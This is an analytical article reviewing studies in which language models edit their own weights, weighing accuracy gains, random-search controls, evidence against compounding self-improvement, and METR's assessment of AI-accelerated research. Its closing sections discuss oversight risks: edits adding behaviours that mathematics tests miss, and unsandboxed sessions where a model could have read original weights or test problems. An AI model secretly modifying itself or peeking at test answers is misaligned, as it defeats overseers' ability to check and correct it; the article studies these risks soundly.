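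The model had also run two earlier sessions without the final check. It withdrew its edit in one, and in the other it submitted an edit that weakened one direction in layer 8 by 5%, which raised accuracy on the new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%. It submitted no edit in two more sessions, which used an earlier version of the main experiment.

### What the 6.6 points consist of

Three-quarters of the layers in this family of models use linear attention. Such a layer doesn't look back at earlier tokens one by one. It keeps a running memory of them, and at each token it retains a share e^(−λ) of what was there, where

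λ = e^A · ln(1 + e^(z + b))

A and b are stored weights, and z depends on the current token. A larger λ means faster forgetting. In session 8 the model added 0.5 to b in all 48 linear-attention layers. If A is 0 and z + b is −3 before the edit, the memory keeps about 95% of its contents per token, and 21% after 32 tokens. After the edit it keeps 92% per token, and 8% after 32 tokens.

The example uses 32 tokens because the model had found a loop of that length in one of its own answers during an earlier session. Its internal vectors returned to almost the same values every 32 tokens while it repeated four sentences about being ready to write down the answer. According to the model, faster forgetting keeps its long reasoning from getting stuck. Fan and colleagues did not test that explanation separately, but the edit reduced the number of answers that ran out of tokens.

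| | Correct | Ran out of tokens | Correct, as a share of finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 57.2% | 33.6% | 86.1% |
| Session 2's edit | 61.3% | 28.8% | 86.1% |
| Session 8's edit | 63.8% | 26.1% | 86.3% |

The last column, the share of finished answers that are right, follows from the other two because an answer still in its thinking stage at the limit counted as wrong. That share hardly changes after the edit. The edited model may be slightly better at solving problems, since the extra answers it finishes may be to harder ones. But nearly all of the gain comes from finishing more answers, as it did with Astra's edit to the small Qwen.

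The two cases differ in that most of the unedited 27B model's answers that ran out of tokens were long rather than stuck in loops. Only 5.6% of all its answers were loops. The limit was 16,384 tokens, half the MIT group's, and a higher one would presumably let some of these answers finish without any edit. Fan and colleagues point out that their edit adds no computation per answer, while a higher limit would. Still, part of the 6.6 points depends on where they set the limit.

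### Smaller models and the role of the experimenter

Fan and colleagues gave the same task to three smaller models from the same family. The 2B model made no edits. It never ran its own weights, 90% of its code failed, and at one point it described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights".

The 4B model tested its edits 17 times. Each time, the unedited copy solved 40–50% of the problems and the edited copy solved none, but the model kept adding changes until it had altered 240 tables of weights. It withdrew them all at the end. The 9B model mostly added random noise to its last layers and tested the results on problems it already got wrong, so the tests couldn't reveal any damage. It submitted its edit, and its accuracy on new problems fell from 47.5% to 0%.

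The paper concludes that the ability to rewrite oneself "emerges with scale". There is less evidence for this than for the 6.6 points, because each smaller model had only one complete session on its own weights. The 27B model had twelve, but only one of them had the same token limit as the smaller models' sessions, and the model withdrew its edit in that one.

Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-WSP* that even Qwen3.5-0.8B, the model Astra repaired, can improve itself if a program runs the experiment for it. The model chooses a table of weights from a list, sees some statistics and up to 64 values from that table, and proposes a simple change, such as adding a number to a block of weights. The program applies the change to a copy of the model and tests it on two batches of practice problems. If the copy solves enough extra problems and does no worse on either batch, the copy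 replaces the current model and proposes the next edit.

In the best runs, GSM8K accuracy rose from about 12% to 62.2% and MATH-500 accuracy from 7.0% to 32.2%. One successful edit changed only 16 numbers. The 2B and 4B models in Fan's experiment may therefore have failed mainly because they couldn't run or interpret tests, which Ling's program does for the model.

The small model's proposals seem to have had little reasoning behind them. It made 11,580 proposals, and 69% were invalid, often because they repeated earlier ones. When the weights were listed in layer order, 62% of the valid edits went to layer 0, the first on the list, compared with only 2.9% when the order was random. Its stated reason for one successful edit was "The cost of one chair is $11", copied from a word problem it had just answered.

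By luck, the top of the list contained something useful. The unmodified model's best result came from lowering A in the first layer by 1.979, which the model had just read as the average of those weights. This multiplies λ by about 0.14, so the layer forgets more slowly. The 27B model's best edit made its layers forget faster, yet both edits reduced the number of unfinished answers. The models and layers differ, but the contrast is one more reason to doubt that these edits correct a particular wrong setting.

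Ling and colleagues also replaced the editing model with a random number generator.

| Best result | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12% | 7% |
| Self-editing, random list | 31.9% | 22.0% |
| Random edits, similar rules | 32.8% | 13.6% |
| Self-editing, list in layer order | 61.0% | 24.7% |
| The same, with further rounds | 62.2% | 32.2% |
| Astra's edit | 66.9% | 49.5% |

Random edits matched self-editing on GSM8K. On MATH-500, they produced no improvement with an equal number of attempts and reached 13.6% only with about 70% more attempts. Random edits were not tested with the ordered list, so there is no fair comparison with the best self-edited models. Astra's edit remains far ahead on MATH-500, which suggests that its careful measurements helped.

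However, one of Astra's other published edits did no better than random search. It set 256 columns in layer 15 to zero and scored 13.8% on MATH-500 in Ling's test, while the best of 352 single random edits scored 14.0%.

### Repairing a damaged copy

A damaged network is a cleaner test of diagnosis because a repair is known to exist. Fan and colleagues took a copy of the 27B model and overwrote eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with noise 200 times as large as the usual spread of its weights. The copy then solved none of the test problems. They gave this copy to the undamaged model and told it only that some values were corrupt.

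The model first made several edits to the earliest layers, which didn't help. It then compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median weight. The largest was 1,397 times the median in the damaged matrix and at most 162 times the median in the others. The model limited every weight in the damaged matrix to 15 times the median, and mistakenly did the same to 19 undamaged matrices.

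| | Mathematics problems | Six image tests |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged model | 58.5% | 84.3% |
| Damaged copy | 0.0% | 7.3% |
| Copy after the model's repair | 33.0% | 70.2% |
| Copy with only the damaged matrix repaired | 55.0% | Not given |

The repair recovered 83% of the normal accuracy on images, although the model had tested it only on text. We would expect this if the repair had fixed the actual fault. The 19 unnecessary changes lowered the mathematics score by 22 points, so the model was better at identifying the fault than at repairing it.

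The fault was also easy to detect. Noise with 20 or 60 times the usual spread barely affected accuracy, so Fan and colleagues had to use damage large enough to break the model, which shows up in a simple statistic. While repairing its own damaged copy, the 9B model printed a number showing that the damaged matrix had eight times the spread of any other, but it didn't react. The larger model may be better at recognising when a result is important.

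The name "self-repair" overstates what happened in this experiment, because a healthy model did all the reasoning and the damaged copy couldn't have repaired anything. The method would still be useful in a data centre where a memory fault had corrupted one copy of a model, though reloading the original file would be simpler.

### Whether one gain leads to another

For recursive self-improvement, an edited model has to be a better editor. Suppose the first round gains g points and each later round gains k times as much as the one before. If k is less than 1, the total approaches

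g + kg + k²g + … = g / (1 − k)

With g = 1.2 and k = 0.5, the total gain cannot exceed 2.4 points, however many rounds are run. Gains grow from round to round only if k is above 1.

Each of the eight consecutive sessions started from the original weights and differed from the others only in its random seed, so a new edit replaced the previous one instead of building on it. Fan and colleagues write of the model that over these sessions "its accuracy only rises", but this describes three submitted edits, which would come in ascending order by chance one time in six. The paper lists sessions run by an already edited model as future work.

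Zhang and Li (2026) ran that test in *Recursive Self-Editing*, using the newer Qwen3.8-27B. In each round, the current model answers 500 fresh problems, studies its mistakes, and writes eight programs that each construct an edit without using gradients. Every edit gets a score on the same 500 hidden problems. If the best edit helps, it becomes part of the model, and the changed model starts the next round.

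| Round | Accuracy on the hidden problems | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 73.95% | |
| 1 | 75.15% | 1.20 |
| 2 | 75.65% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 75.75% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 76.45% | 0.70 |
| 5 | 76.45% | 0.00 |

These gains don't grow, and none of the eight edits in the last round helped. The total of 2.50 points also overstates the improvement, because picking the best of eight scores favours edits that happened to do well on those particular problems. On 500 problems not used for the selection, accuracy rose by 1.45 points, from 76.30% to 77.75%.

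That is 29 more right answers out of 2,000. Fan and colleagues' evaluation had twice as many answers per problem, and its margins of error were still about 1.5 points either way, so the whole gain over five rounds could be chance. Zhang and Li write that the edited model "keeps writing useful edits", but their results are too weak to support this. They also did not run a control in which the original model wrote every edit, so even a clear gain would not have shown that the edited model had become a better editor.

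Ling and colleagues did run that control with the small Qwen. The original model proposed all the edits, and only the problem-solving copy changed. On average, this worked about as well as letting the editor change too.

Ling and colleagues conclude that the model "does not become any better as an editor", and their longer runs also support this. The best runs kept improving, in one case from 28.7% to 62.2% on GSM8K, but mostly because they came across the useful edit in layer 0. The researchers had also picked some runs in advance to see what an ordinary run achieves. Of the three on MATH-500, one gained three points over its last eight rounds, one ended where it started and one fell from 28.4% to 23.4%.

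So far there is no evidence of compounding. This is only weak evidence against compounding in stronger models, because the 0.8B model was a poor editor to begin with and Zhang and Li ran only five rounds. There is also little reason to expect compounding from these particular edits. Helping a model finish its answers within a limit might make it a slightly more reliable editor, but the number of unfinished answers limits how much it can gain.

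### Keeping track of a model that edits itself

An edit could change a model's behaviour without making it more capable, so the concern about visibility remains even if gains are small. Zhang and Li accept edits based only on mathematics scores, as does Ling's program. Ling and colleagues warn that self-editing may introduce behaviours that a mathematics test doesn't measure.

These edits are in one respect easier to inspect than the changes training makes, because Zhang and Li store each accepted edit as a short program that a person can read, rerun or undo. But as the chair explanation shows, a reader can learn exactly which weights changed and still have no reliable account of why.

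The sessions themselves also need watching. In Fan's earlier sessions, nothing stopped a model's code from reading other files on the computer, including the original weights, which would have made the repair trivial. The researchers checked all 573 pieces of code afterwards and found that no model had opened a weights file or a test problem. They blocked this access for the eight later sessions. They are enthusiastic about self-rewriting, but they want every new version of a model to be tested for safety as well as performance, and then approved by a person before anyone uses it.

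### Improving the training instead

doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), published four days after the MIT post, follows a path closer to Goedecke's forecast. The company puts an AI agent inside a training run. The agent looks for things the network is failing to learn, then changes the data, the training objective, the update rule or the architecture. Often it adds what doubleAI calls a code layer, a small program that becomes part of the network. Gradient descent still trains everything else, including how far the network relies on each program.

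The clearest result is on CLRS-Text, a test on classical algorithms such as sorting. An ordinary transformer handled the input sizes it saw in training but failed on the sizes in between, even with twice the training. Code layers raised accuracy on those sizes from 33% to 79%. A sorting program works for any number of items, so it supplies the generality the network lacked. Astra's Breakout player relied on the same advantage.

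DoubleAI also used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open Chinese model, as the agent working on itself. The model's accuracy on two 2026 mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT, rose from 64% to 71% with a code layer that reads its internal vectors. That is a gain of roughly four problems out of about 60. The company thinks models will soon train and redesign themselves, with people setting "only the goal and the rules". Its experiments are at most early signs of this, but they don't require a model to understand millions of trained weights.

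AI already contributes to AI research on a much larger scale by more ordinary means. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research.

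Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration. Anthropic said it based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

Neither statement is based on weight editing. METR made its assessment in October, before the MIT post appeared, and Anthropic was referring to its progress as a whole. Doubling the rate of improvement at a leading laboratory is also far more important than raising an open model's score on a mathematics test by a few points. If AI systems are beginning to speed up their own development, the available evidence suggests that they are doing so through research and training, as Goedecke expected.

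The process is still not easy to observe from outside. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore already have trouble judging how much AI is accelerating AI research, even if no model is secretly editing its own weights.
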